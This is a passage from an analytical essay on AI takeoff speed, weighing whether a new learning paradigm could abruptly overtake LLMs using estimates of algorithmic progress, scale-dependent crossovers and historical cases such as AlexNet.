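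They disagree about how much work remains when the new method first surpasses LLMs at something important. Suppose each of the 20 innovations takes ten person-years to discover. If the method surpasses LLMs after ten of them, 100 person-years remain, and a team of 15 needs almost seven years. If it does so only after 17, 30 person-years remain, and the same team finishes in two years. Every improvement in LLMs means a new method needs more of the innovations to stand out. A method that would have amazed people in 2019 might attract no attention in late 2026. This favors Byrnes's view, and will favor it more if LLMs keep improving and the new innovations don't work in combination with them.

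Engineers may also discover the parts in a different order from evolution. One commenter compared this to copying a modern steam engine. Inventors developed the engine step by step from cruder ones that worked, but someone copying it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. The commenter also suggested that rat brains may already contain all the fundamental insights. If so, evolution still had to grow extra blood vessels and prevent brain cancer to get from rats to humans, whereas a programmer could scale up the algorithm by changing one number and buying more GPUs.

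Byrnes argues that anyone who expects a gradual transition needs to name a bottleneck that would let the new method do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work. He rules out speed and copying as bottlenecks because software is easy to speed up and copy. He also thinks that researchers who understood the brain in outline could quickly fill in the details from some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers.

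Byrnes's critics named two things that would slow down a method that was already impressive. Greenblatt pointed to the slow work of making it 1,000 times more efficient, during which the supply of chips could limit progress, and the other commenter pointed to the innovations still needed. Byrnes has reasons to think that these obstacles are small or come before that point, but his reasons rest largely on the simplicity of an algorithm that nobody has seen. His estimate of at most 30 person-years is possible, but it lies at one end of a wide range.

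### The Riemann hypothesis

A more basic objection is that somebody would already have found such a powerful method if it existed. Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies are rarely delayed for years by a single missing idea, but he lists some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. In 2025 he also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that Christiano and Yudkowsky had discussed. Nobody had proved it, even though a proof would have brought lasting fame and a million-dollar prize. Byrnes argued that the proof could still be simple, because many proofs that are elegant in hindsight took a lot of work to discover. A simple core of intelligence could remain undiscovered for the same reason.

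AI has since proved the hypothesis. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he found with Claude, the company's LLM. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that it passed all the checks.

So far the proof doesn't look like a simple idea that everyone had missed. A written version runs to about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). The argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). But the first version of a proof doesn't show how simple it can become. Rubinstein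 records that five days after the announcement, a group at Anthropic posted a version with about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter. Alpöge himself expects the proof to become far simpler.

The timing fits Byrnes's picture better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of combining two ideas, one of them new, from a much simpler setting. The problem had gone 167 years without a proof, and Alpöge's timeline covers 41 days, from a related OpenAI result on October 6 to the finished proof on November 16. Hardly anyone outside expected it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050.

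On the other hand, the problem was solved within months of AI companies applying their best systems to mathematics. Byrnes had said that billions of dollars might not have been enough to solve it. The proof is some evidence that a well-funded search finds what individuals miss, as Christiano argued. It is weaker evidence about whether a hidden learning algorithm exists, and by Christiano's and Yudkowsky's own forecasts it only slightly favors Yudkowsky's view of takeoff.

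### Are LLMs only research tools?

The proof is a bigger problem for Byrnes's claim that LLMs would help researchers find the next paradigm only in the way that search engines and programming software do. Alpöge chose the direction of the work, but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". One step links constructions called theta lifts to study a sum of length X. Claude suggested a chain of length √X, which Alpöge thought would astonish other mathematicians. A search engine doesn't make suggestions like that. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilled jockey on a very fast horse. That seems about right, since Claude contributed important ideas but an expert guided it for months.

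Byrnes can still distinguish mathematics with a proof checker from open-ended invention. He has argued that an LLM that keeps training on its own conclusions will lock in its mistakes and get worse over time. A proof checker such as Lean prevents this by rejecting false steps. Researchers can also test a new learning algorithm by running it and measuring the results, but on Byrnes's account an incomplete version would give little sign of being on the right track. If he is right, the algorithm will be hard for LLMs to discover by trial and error, and outsiders will fail to notice it for the same reason.

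Who discovers the new paradigm matters for how it would arrive, although Byrnes also says that he doesn't much mind who does, because he is worried about what happens afterwards. If 1,000 AI agents could each do research at the pace of one person, they would do 30 person-years of work in 11 days, unless experiments held them up. The visible stage could then be even shorter than Byrnes expects. However, those agents would probably belong to a large AI company, which could also afford to run the inefficient early versions that Greenblatt predicts.

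## How much of the incumbent's strength is accumulated engineering?

Greenblatt and Byrnes disagree about how much work it takes to turn a method's core idea into a well-made system. If years of refinement have made LLMs thousands of times more efficient, a new paradigm with only a better core idea will stay behind them for a long time. If refinement has made them only ten times more efficient, a much better algorithm could overtake them almost at once. Estimates of the gain for LLMs range from about ten times to many thousands, partly because researchers count different things.

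### Measuring progress in algorithms

The usual approach is to estimate how much less training compute a model needs each year to reach the same performance. The researcher Anson Ho describes two ways to do this in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI's newsletter. One is to choose a level of performance, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draw a line through them. The other is to fit a statistical model of compute, performance and date to all the data. Both rely on models that people trained for other purposes, so neither is a controlled experiment.

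The best-known estimate takes the statistical route. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They began with a standard formula for how badly a model predicts text:

L = A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

Here L is the error (the loss), N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fit to the data. They then let N and D grow exponentially with the publication date, so that a later model performs as if it were larger and trained on more text than it was. They measure progress by the rate of that growth.

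Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, efficiency would grow nearly threefold each year and about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. But they called this a naive extrapolation, and no two models in their data differed in efficiency by even 10,000-fold. They also estimated that training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, and credited this growth with 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance. Even at the low end of that range, LLMs owe more of their strength to computing power than to engineering, and a rich challenger could also buy computing power.

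The 22,000-fold figure has two other weaknesses as a measure of the engineering lead. It includes the Transformer, which the statistical model estimated to be 7.2 times as efficient as earlier designs, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. It also assumes that all developers are equally skilled in any given year. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, argued that this could distort the result badly, and Ho accepts that the true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

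### Taking a Transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the differences were small. A newer way of encoding each word's position in the text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer formula for the artificial neurons reduced it by a factor of 1.17. The largest single gain, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the step that keeps signals inside the network at a manageable size.

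The gains shrank further when the changes were combined. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" with four components returned to roughly their 2017 form. Multiplying the separate results predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Multiplying the improvements reported in separate papers will probably overestimate the incumbent's lead for the same reason.

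At this small scale, all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, added up to a gain of 7.9. To look for the rest of the gain, they compared models of different sizes. The loss above the minimum that any model can reach scaled as compute to the power −0.093 for a modern Transformer and −0.067 for an LSTM. These exponents imply that the Transformer's compute advantage nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold. The Retro Transformer's exponent was −0.089, almost the same as the modern Transformer's.

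| Scale of comparison | Transformer's gain over the LSTM | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Performance a Transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP | 7.9 | Measured |
| Performance a Transformer reaches with about 3×10¹⁶ FLOP | 29 | Measured |
| Typical budget of 2017 | 77 | Extrapolated |
| Typical budget of 2023, about 10²² FLOP | 352 | Extrapolated |

The other large gain came from the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text, known as Chinchilla scaling after a DeepMind model. Gundlach and colleagues put this gain at a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets. Everything else they counted contributed a factor of 2.6, including a factor of 2 taken from other studies. Multiplying 352, 3.7 and 2.6 gives their total of about 3,360, a factor of 6.5 below the 22,000.

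Most of that total is the advantage of one core idea over another. Only the changes made after the Transformer's invention count toward its engineering lead, and together they give a factor of about 10 (3.7 × 2.6). If the unexplained factor of 6.5 is also engineering, the lead rises to about 60, which is still far below 22,000.

The extrapolation is the weakest part of the study, since it extends results from tiny models across at least four orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% either way, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. That uncertainty mostly affects the factor of 352, because the small gains from later refinements don't depend on the LSTM's exponent. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) also reports a small gain from a separate experiment. In tests on a reduced version of GPT-2, OpenAI's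 2019 language model, three improvements that work at every scale together gave a gain of about a factor of 3.5.

The study also explains how efficiency can appear to improve steadily every year without any new discoveries. If developers keep the same modern Transformer design and train it with more compute each year, its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, because the gap between the two widens with scale, but doesn't grow at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, gives a similar comparison using an earlier version of the study's figures. The gain from 2017 to 2025 is 21,400-fold if compute grows as it did historically, but 155-fold if compute stays fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the switch to Transformers accounts for nearly all of that.

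### What Byrnes thinks the progress consists of

Byrnes used the study to defend his view that little work would remain once a new paradigm became impressive. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides the improvements in LLMs into five kinds:

- **The core learning algorithm.** Apart from the Transformer and good settings for it, he guesses that improvements since 2018 come to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year.
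- **Long context.** Several inventions let models work with long documents without running out of memory. He considers these very important but can't put a number on them.
- **Optimizations.** Engineers fit the software to particular chips and model sizes. He guesses that this might be worth 20 times compared with a hasty first version, and perhaps 3 times compared with a version that has already had months of work.
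- **Data.** Developers filter text more carefully, pay experts to write new material, and use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs or internal states of another.
- **Post-training.** Reinforcement learning, human ratings and similar methods give a model new abilities, which he doesn't think a single efficiency figure can capture.

Optimizations can't keep multiplying forever, because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time. Byrnes also argues that much of this work only prevents losses. As companies connect more chips, the chips spend more time waiting for each other, and engineers work to recover that time. One commenter collected figures that support him. Developers of large training runs reported using about 30% of their chips' theoretical speed in 2019 and 38% to 55% in runs from 2022 to 2025.

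As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Karpathy put the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 at about $43,000 and the cost of training nanochat at $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, a better learning algorithm for 5, optimizations for 2.5 and better data for 8, which multiply to 600. He guessed these factors to see whether his account could fit the facts, and says that he has never trained an LLM and did not check the details. If they are about right, someone who had today's chips and data but had to rediscover everything else would start out paying only 12.5 times what nanochat cost to train.

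His emphasis on data has since gained some experimental support. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models with different combinations of them. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The newest recipe and the newest data together improved it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, much less than the roughly 44-fold gain from multiplying the two separate factors.

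Patel and Han warn against concluding that the work on models was unimportant. Large training runs fail in ways small ones don't, with numbers inside the network growing out of control or the chips running out of memory. Much of the research on models has gone into making large runs possible. Small experiments don't measure the value of this work, so it is hard to say how much the incumbent's engineering contributes at full scale. A newcomer that needed only ten chips, as Byrnes expects, might avoid most of these problems.

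### Evidence for a larger lead

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a much higher estimate in 2025, guessing that better algorithms and more efficient use of hardware were improving LLMs about fourfold a year. He said that every leading company regularly finds improvements of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and very occasionally 10x. Seven years at a fourfold rate would give a gain of about 16,000-fold. Even allowing for slower progress in earlier years, Byrnes thinks Amodei's account implies a gain of at least 3,000-fold, which he finds unbelievable.

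Byrnes suspects that Amodei is counting some gains twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' speed, then buys more chips, and slow connections between them reduce that to 40%. It then writes better software that brings it back to 60%. Amodei might call this a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms, but an outsider who counts the new chips as extra compute has already included that gain. This could explain part of the difference between their estimates. Still, Amodei can see his company's unpublished methods, while Byrnes has only public information.

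One commenter on Byrnes's essay gave an example of how large an unpublished advantage could be. Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two public families of models from 2023 on a test of common sense, using about a tenth of the compute. Nothing in DeepMind's description of the model obviously explained the difference. Byrnes thinks the reason may be that DeepMind trained Gopher on about 20 times as much text from books. That seems plausible, but needing the same kind of text would still have been a barrier for a competitor.

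The commenter also listed many techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including an optimizer said to be worth a factor of 2 by itself. Their study stops in 2023, so it can't show how much engineering has been added since.

The clearest sign that Gundlach and colleagues underestimate the lead is their figure for mixture-of-experts models, which divide a network into many parts, called experts, and use only a few for each word. They counted this as a twofold gain. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, one of 7 times at 10²² FLOP and the other of 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both, the gain kept growing with compute. A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the Gundlach study, explains why many comparisons might understate the gain. A mixture-of-experts model needs more training text for each parameter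 in use, so giving it the same amount as an ordinary model makes it look worse than it is. With the right amounts of text, the commenter estimates a threefold gain when one in eight experts is active and a sixfold gain when one in 32 is.

Replacing the twofold gain with a sevenfold or twentyfold one raises the total for engineering after the Transformer from about 10 to about 35 or 95. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different scales and assumes that the gains multiply, which they often don't. But it suggests that the upper end of the plausible range for the core algorithm is closer to 100 than to 10.

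The highest yearly estimates measure catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed for a given level of ability falls after a model first reaches it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, draws a line through the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025 at each of several benchmark scores. The median line shows compute falling 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gives 60-fold. MIRI expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

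Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that the method was unreliable because some of the individual lines implied barely any progress and others more than 19,000-fold a year. He also thought the result was too high, because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks and reasoning models move some of the compute from training to use. But he agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress. Ho's guess for all software progress, including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.

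Ho found his own estimate of a tenfold gain each year hard to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would imply a million-fold gain between two fairly similar algorithms. He thinks better data explains much of the difference, along with the growing advantage of Transformers at scale. Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, can be especially powerful. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute.

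High rates of catch-up therefore don't necessarily mean that LLMs have a lead that a different method would struggle to overcome. Much of the gain may come from copying stronger LLMs, which anyone who can learn from their outputs can do. A method that can't use those outputs doesn't get this help, though it may not need it.

### How long would a newcomer stay behind?

Suppose a new algorithm is 100 times as compute-efficient as the untuned Transformer, and both sides have the same amount of compute. If tuning has made the incumbent 10 to 30 times as efficient, the new algorithm starts 3 to 10 times ahead. If tuning has made the incumbent 3,000 times as efficient, the new algorithm starts 30 times behind. Its developers would then need about three years to catch up if they tripled its efficiency every year while LLMs stood still, and longer if LLMs kept improving. At that rate, and with LLMs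 standing still, an algorithm that started no better than the untuned Transformer would need two to three years to make up a factor of 10 to 30, and more than seven to make up a factor of 3,000.

The experiments favor the lower range for the core algorithm. Thousands become plausible only if the lead also includes data, long context, post-training and whatever the companies keep secret. A small lead weakens any argument that relies on slow engineering to provide a warning, but it doesn't refute Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff, which depends more on investors noticing a method early than on the method being slow to refine. He himself guessed in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given a big budget and the hardware, data and ordinary software of 2017, could nearly match the best machine learning of 2017 within three years. That is 60 person-years, only twice Byrnes's upper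 limit for the new paradigm.

A large supply of compute can also make up for poor engineering. Forethought imagines a world where nobody discovered the Transformer until 2026, and argues that even a very badly built one would then be obviously better than an LSTM, perhaps by 100 times instead of 1,000. The comparison is a little unfair to the LSTM, which would have had another nine years of tuning. But a new paradigm whose advantage grows with scale could still overcome poor engineering in the same way, if somebody tried it on a large enough computer.

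How much the remaining lead matters depends on which parts of it the newcomer needs. The brain-like method that Byrnes expects would make the incumbent's data work largely irrelevant, and its low compute needs would let developers test ideas much faster than LLM researchers can. But a method that learned by acting would still need an environment to act in, and building good simulated worlds and exercises might be a form of data engineering too.

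Post-training is harder to dismiss. One of Byrnes's commenters argued that it should count as an efficiency gain, because a small model with post-training can match a much larger one without it. Epoch AI puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. A paradigm that learned by reinforcement from the beginning might not need a separate stage to make it reason, but its developers would still have to make it do what users ask.

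## When does a better algorithm outweigh the incumbent's lead?

A challenger with a good enough core idea can afford poor engineering, and a rich one can make up for a lot with computing power. To weigh these against each other, it helps to split the efficiency in effective compute into two factors:

effective compute = algorithm factor × engineering factor × training compute

The algorithm factor measures how efficient the core idea is before tuning, and the engineering factor measures how much tuning has improved that efficiency. Only the ratios between the two sides matter, so the simplest choice is to set both of the incumbent's factors to 1. The challenger is ahead if its algorithmic advantage is larger than the engineering gap multiplied by the compute gap.

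### A fixed advantage

Suppose, as an illustration, that the challenger's core algorithm is 1,000 times better than the incumbent's and its engineering is 30 times worse. The challenger then gets about 33 times as much out of each FLOP (1,000 / 30). Suppose also that a small laboratory trains the challenger with 10²² FLOP, while the incumbent's developers use 10²⁷.

The laboratory's system has about 3.3×10²³ effective compute, 3,000 times less than the incumbent. If a large company trained the same method with 10²⁷ FLOP, its effective compute would be 3.3×10²⁸, or 33 times more than the incumbent's. The method would match the incumbent's effective compute at 3×10²⁵ FLOP of training.

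Turning these factors into years requires a growth rate. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025), an essay from an AI safety organization, puts the growth of training compute at 3.5-fold a year and the contribution of better algorithms at about 4.5-fold, or roughly 16-fold combined. At that rate, a factor of 3,000 is 2.9 years of normal progress and a factor of 33 is 1.3 years. The laboratory's system would therefore perform like the best LLM of nearly three years earlier, and few people would notice it. The company's system would perform like an LLM expected 15 months later. The rate is a guess, but the result doesn't depend on it very much. Epoch AI's figures, 4.5-fold for compute and 3-fold for algorithms, give gaps of 3.1 and 1.3 years.

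The size of the engineering gap matters more. Estimates of what tuning has done for LLMs run from about 10 times to 3,000 times, and across that range the answer changes sign:

| Challenger's engineering | Trained with 10²² FLOP | Trained with 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times worse | 1,000 times behind (2.5 years) | 100 times ahead (1.7 years) |
| 30 times worse | 3,000 times behind (2.9 years) | 33 times ahead (1.3 years) |
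| 3,000 times worse | 300,000 times behind (4.5 years) | 3 times behind (5 months) |

Greenblatt gave about a 10% chance to a leap equal to two years of normal progress, which at this rate is a factor of about 250. Even the most favorable row falls short of that. But the lead would probably keep growing after the first large run, because the challenger's developers could start on the tuning that the incumbent has already had. In the middle row, that tuning is worth up to another factor of 30.

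### An advantage that grows with scale

The first example assumes that the challenger's advantage is the same at every budget. If the advantage depends on scale, a method can be worse in every experiment a researcher can afford and still be better at the frontier.

Here is a second invented example. Let C be training compute in units of 10¹⁸ FLOP, and suppose that the two methods make errors of

- incumbent: C^−0.05
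- challenger: 1.5 × C^−0.08

The challenger starts with 50% more error, but its error falls faster. The crossover is where the two are equal:

C^−0.05 = 1.5 × C^−0.08, so C^0.03 = 1.5, so C = 1.5^(1/0.03) ≈ 740,000

In ordinary units that is about 7×10²³ FLOP. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, where C′ is the compute the incumbent needs to match a challenger trained with compute C. Setting C′^−0.05 equal to 1.5 × C^−0.08 gives C′ = C^1.6 / 1.5^20. Since 1.5^20 is about 3,325, the gain is C^0.6 / 3,325.

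| Training compute (FLOP) | Incumbent's error | Challenger's error | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.79 | 1.04 | 1/210 |
| 10²² | 0.63 | 0.72 | 1/13 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.2 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.45 | 0.41 | 4.8 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.40 | 0.34 | 19 |
| 10²⁷ | 0.35 | 0.29 | 75 |

A researcher who compares the two methods at 10²⁰ FLOP finds that the new one wastes more than 99% of its compute. A company that compares them at 10²⁷ finds that LLMs would need 75 times as much compute to keep up. (Matching the incumbent's own result at 10²⁷ takes the challenger about 7×10²⁵ FLOP, only 15 times less. With scale-dependent methods, the size of the gain depends on whose result you hold fixed.)

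The difference in exponents assumed here, 0.03, is close to the 0.026 that Gundlach and colleagues found between the LSTM and the Transformer. But the Transformer was already ahead at the smallest scale they report, so their curves diverge without crossing. Forethought gives two cases nearer to a crossing. The 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text makes almost no difference at 10²⁰ FLOP but is worth ten times or more at frontier scale. And according to a paper it cites on data filtering, discarding poor text helps small training runs but hurts large ones, so with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Training on unfiltered text would then be a real example of a method that does worse at a researcher's scale but better at a company's. But both cases are adjustments within the LLM paradigm, and they don't show that a whole new paradigm would behave this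 way.

The later someone discovers a method like the one in the example, the bigger its effect. If someone discovered it when the largest training runs used 10²⁴ FLOP, it would have a 1.2-fold advantage, which would look like an ordinary refinement. If nobody discovered it until the largest runs used 10²⁷ FLOP, the advantage would be 75-fold. Forethought argues that growing compute also makes such methods easier to find, because a larger advantage is noticeable even against a well-tuned rival. That should limit how long a method can go undiscovered, provided somebody tries it at a large scale.

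### What outsiders see

Suppose the challenger's developers publish every result and multiply their compute by ten every six months, while the best LLM stays at 10²⁷ FLOP. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the challenger has just overtaken LLMs at equal compute but is still about 840 times behind the best one. At 10²⁵ it is 21 times behind, at 10²⁶ it is about twice as far along, and at 10²⁷ it is 75 times ahead.

People who compare the methods at equal compute get about a year of warning. They might get more, because the challenger's steeper slope is visible from the start. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts its error by 17%, compared with 11% for the incumbent. People who look only at the best available system see no change until the run at 10²⁶ FLOP, then rapid improvement. One tenfold step multiplies the challenger's effective compute by about 40, which equals 16 months of normal progress at Redwood's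 rate. So even a scale-up done in public can look abrupt if the steps are large.

If the developers scale compute from 10²⁰ to 10²⁷ in one step, the last public result before the jump will be a method 210 times worse than LLMs at equal compute, and the next will be a system about a year and a half of normal progress ahead of everything else.

No sensible company would stake its largest training run on a method that had always lost to the incumbent, so it would test the method at intermediate sizes first. Those tests take very little time on a big cluster. A cluster that needs 100 days for 10²⁷ FLOP needs ten days for 10²⁶, one day for 10²⁵ and less than three hours for 10²⁴. Its owner could run all three smaller tests in under two weeks and see the new method overtake the old one during them. The progress would look smooth to the company's researchers, but outsiders would know about it only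 if the company told them.

A visible jump therefore requires a crossover well below the compute that somebody already has, and a scale-up that is fast or secret. If the starting handicap in the example were 1.86 instead of 1.5, the curves would cross at 10²⁷ FLOP. The challenger would only tie with LLMs on its first full-scale run, and if budgets then grew 4.5-fold a year, its advantage would grow about 2.5-fold a year. The trend would bend rather than jump, much as Christiano expects. If the crossover is low but the developers scale up slowly and in public, investors and rivals have time to react. The room for a sudden scale-up depends on the stock of chips.

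Crossovers are also hard to predict, since the change from 1.5 to 1.86 moved this one by a factor of more than 1,000. Changing the challenger's exponent has a similar effect. The curves cross at 2.5×10²² FLOP if the exponent is 0.09 and at 6.4×10²⁶ FLOP if it is 0.07. A researcher with a few small runs could easily mistake 0.08 for either, so two teams could look at the same results and disagree about whether the method will overtake LLMs next month or only with the largest training runs anyone can afford.

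### Multiplication and the crossover nobody reaches

A better growth rate doesn't help if the new algorithm overtakes the old one only on inputs too large to matter in practice. Multiplying large whole numbers is a clear example. The method taught in school takes about n² steps for numbers with n digits. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n × log n × log log n steps, and guessed that the fewest possible was about n × log n. Harvey and van der Hoeven reached that limit in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, with a method that breaks the numbers into blocks and processes them using multidimensional Fourier transforms.

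Harvey and van der Hoeven's proof needs 1,729 dimensions. The estimates behind it take effect only for numbers of at least 2^(1729^12) bits, according to *Integer Multiplication in NlogN Time* (2019), a post on a computer science blog. No computer could store such a number, because even the count of its digits has far more digits than there are grains of sand on Earth. At realistic sizes, the possible gain is also small. For a number of a billion bits, log log n is about 5, so removing that factor from the running time could make multiplication at most about five times faster. Harvey and van der Hoeven did not try to design a practical method, and wrote that Schönhage and Strassen's was probably still the most widely used for large numbers.

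In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm for multiplying n-bit integers that beats n × log n. It takes about n × (log n)^(1−ε) steps, where ε was at first 2⁻¹⁸², or roughly 10⁻⁵⁵. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, calls this an enormous improvement, because in theory any positive ε is a bigger gain than all the progress since 1971. The algorithm still offers no practical gain. By October 12 other people had raised ε to about 0.0016, according to Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records. That would save half a percent on billion-bit numbers, before counting the algorithm's much larger overheads.

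OpenAI's later result on the Fourier transform, the main ingredient of fast multiplication, cuts the log n factor in the running time to about its square root. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, calculates that this could save at most a factor of four or five on a million samples, again before overheads. Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, describes an OpenAI algorithm with the crossover written into the program. The algorithm, for a famous logic problem called satisfiability, tries every possibility unless the problem has more variables than 10 raised to a power of over 20 digits. That threshold is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 10⁸⁰.

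Computer scientists call such algorithms galactic, and Vitalik (*What AI math is like*, 2026) thinks most, but not all, of AI's recent algorithmic discoveries are galactic. They may still lead to practical uses. Cook (*Faster Fourier Transform*, 2026) sees no practical value for now in the October result on Fourier transforms but thinks the gap could widen. Aaronson (*The Mathocalypse*, 2026) expects that people who understood the new ideas would find practical uses for some of them.

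A theorist can prove the growth rate of these algorithms without running them, but AI researchers mostly learn about a method by training models with it. A learning method that overtook the incumbent only at an impractically large scale would look like a failure, so it is unlikely to become a well-known challenger. Still, these algorithms are a good reason to distrust a claim that a new method "scales better" if nobody can say roughly where it overtakes the incumbent.

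### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The errors in the example represent loss, which is a poor guide to ability. Gundlach and colleagues subtract 1.9 from the loss before fitting their curves because they estimate that no model can get below that. With the 1.9 added back, the example at 10²⁷ FLOP gives a loss of 2.25 for the incumbent and 2.19 for the challenger, so a 75-fold advantage in compute produces a 3% difference in loss. Whether users would notice depends on what that 3% consists of, which the curves don't show. Ability can also improve while loss stays the same. Redwood Research cites a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms when researchers measure loss, but guesses 4.5-fold for useful tasks, largely because of reinforcement learning.

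A new paradigm might not follow a smooth curve either. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a model has nothing to learn from until it solves some of them. Forethought therefore suspects that the technique does little or nothing below a certain scale, though it finds no conclusive evidence. Small runs of such a method would show no trend to extrapolate, so its success at a larger scale might surprise even its developers. Curves can also flatten, which would prevent a predicted crossover.

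The formula fits Byrnes's scenario least well. He expects the new method to need about 2×10²² FLOP. To match an LLM trained with 10²⁷, it would have to be 50,000 times as efficient, and with engineering 30 times worse, its core algorithm would have to be 1.5 million times better. Gundlach and colleagues put the Transformer's gain over the LSTM at 352 for a 2023 budget. A gain of 1.5 million sounds wildly implausible if both methods follow the same scaling curve, but Byrnes thinks no amount of compute would let LLMs do what the new method will do. If he is right, no C′ exists for those abilities, and the compute-equivalent gain is undefined.

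## Did earlier paradigms in AI begin ahead or behind?

The arithmetic shows which combinations of algorithm, engineering and compute would put a challenger ahead of LLMs, but not how often they occur. Eight earlier changes of method in AI give some idea. Newer systems have since surpassed the ones described here. For each change, published results show roughly how long the new method trailed, what it won first, how large that win was compared with earlier progress, and how fast other researchers switched.

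### Image recognition

Neural networks trailed other methods at recognizing photographs for more than 20 years. In the 1980s researchers learned to train them with backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error. Networks with many layers should have given the best results, but they were very hard to train, and many researchers gave up on them. In a prologue to a reprint of their 2012 paper *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton blamed a shortage of labeled examples and computing power. On handwritten digits, where a small dataset is enough, neural networks were already close to human accuracy.

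The ImageNet contest began in 2010. Its entrants trained programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and a program got a test image right if the correct label was among its five guesses. Nobody entered a deep learning model in the first two years, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). The field therefore had no measurement of whether neural networks were behind on a dataset of this size, or by how much.

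In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered AlexNet in the ImageNet contest, where it was the only deep learning model that year. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that AlexNet got 16.4% of the images wrong, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning error had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, so the 2012 runner-up did slightly worse than the 2011 winner.

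AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet's improvement equaled three years of progress at the earlier rate if the error rate is assumed to fall steadily, four if the logarithm of the error rate is assumed to fall steadily, and six if the reciprocal of the error rate is assumed to rise steadily. These estimates are not very reliable, because the earlier trend consists of two data points.

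AlexNet is the best precedent for Byrnes's small group with a gaming GPU. Three people at a university trained it in five to six days on two graphics cards made for home computers, and it beat every other entry in the contest by ten percentage points. But the core method was decades old and public. The first win also left a lot of room for improvement. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a trained person's error rate as about 5%, and neural networks didn't beat that until 2015, when the winning error was 3.57%. In the three years between, many teams had added layers, better hardware and new techniques.

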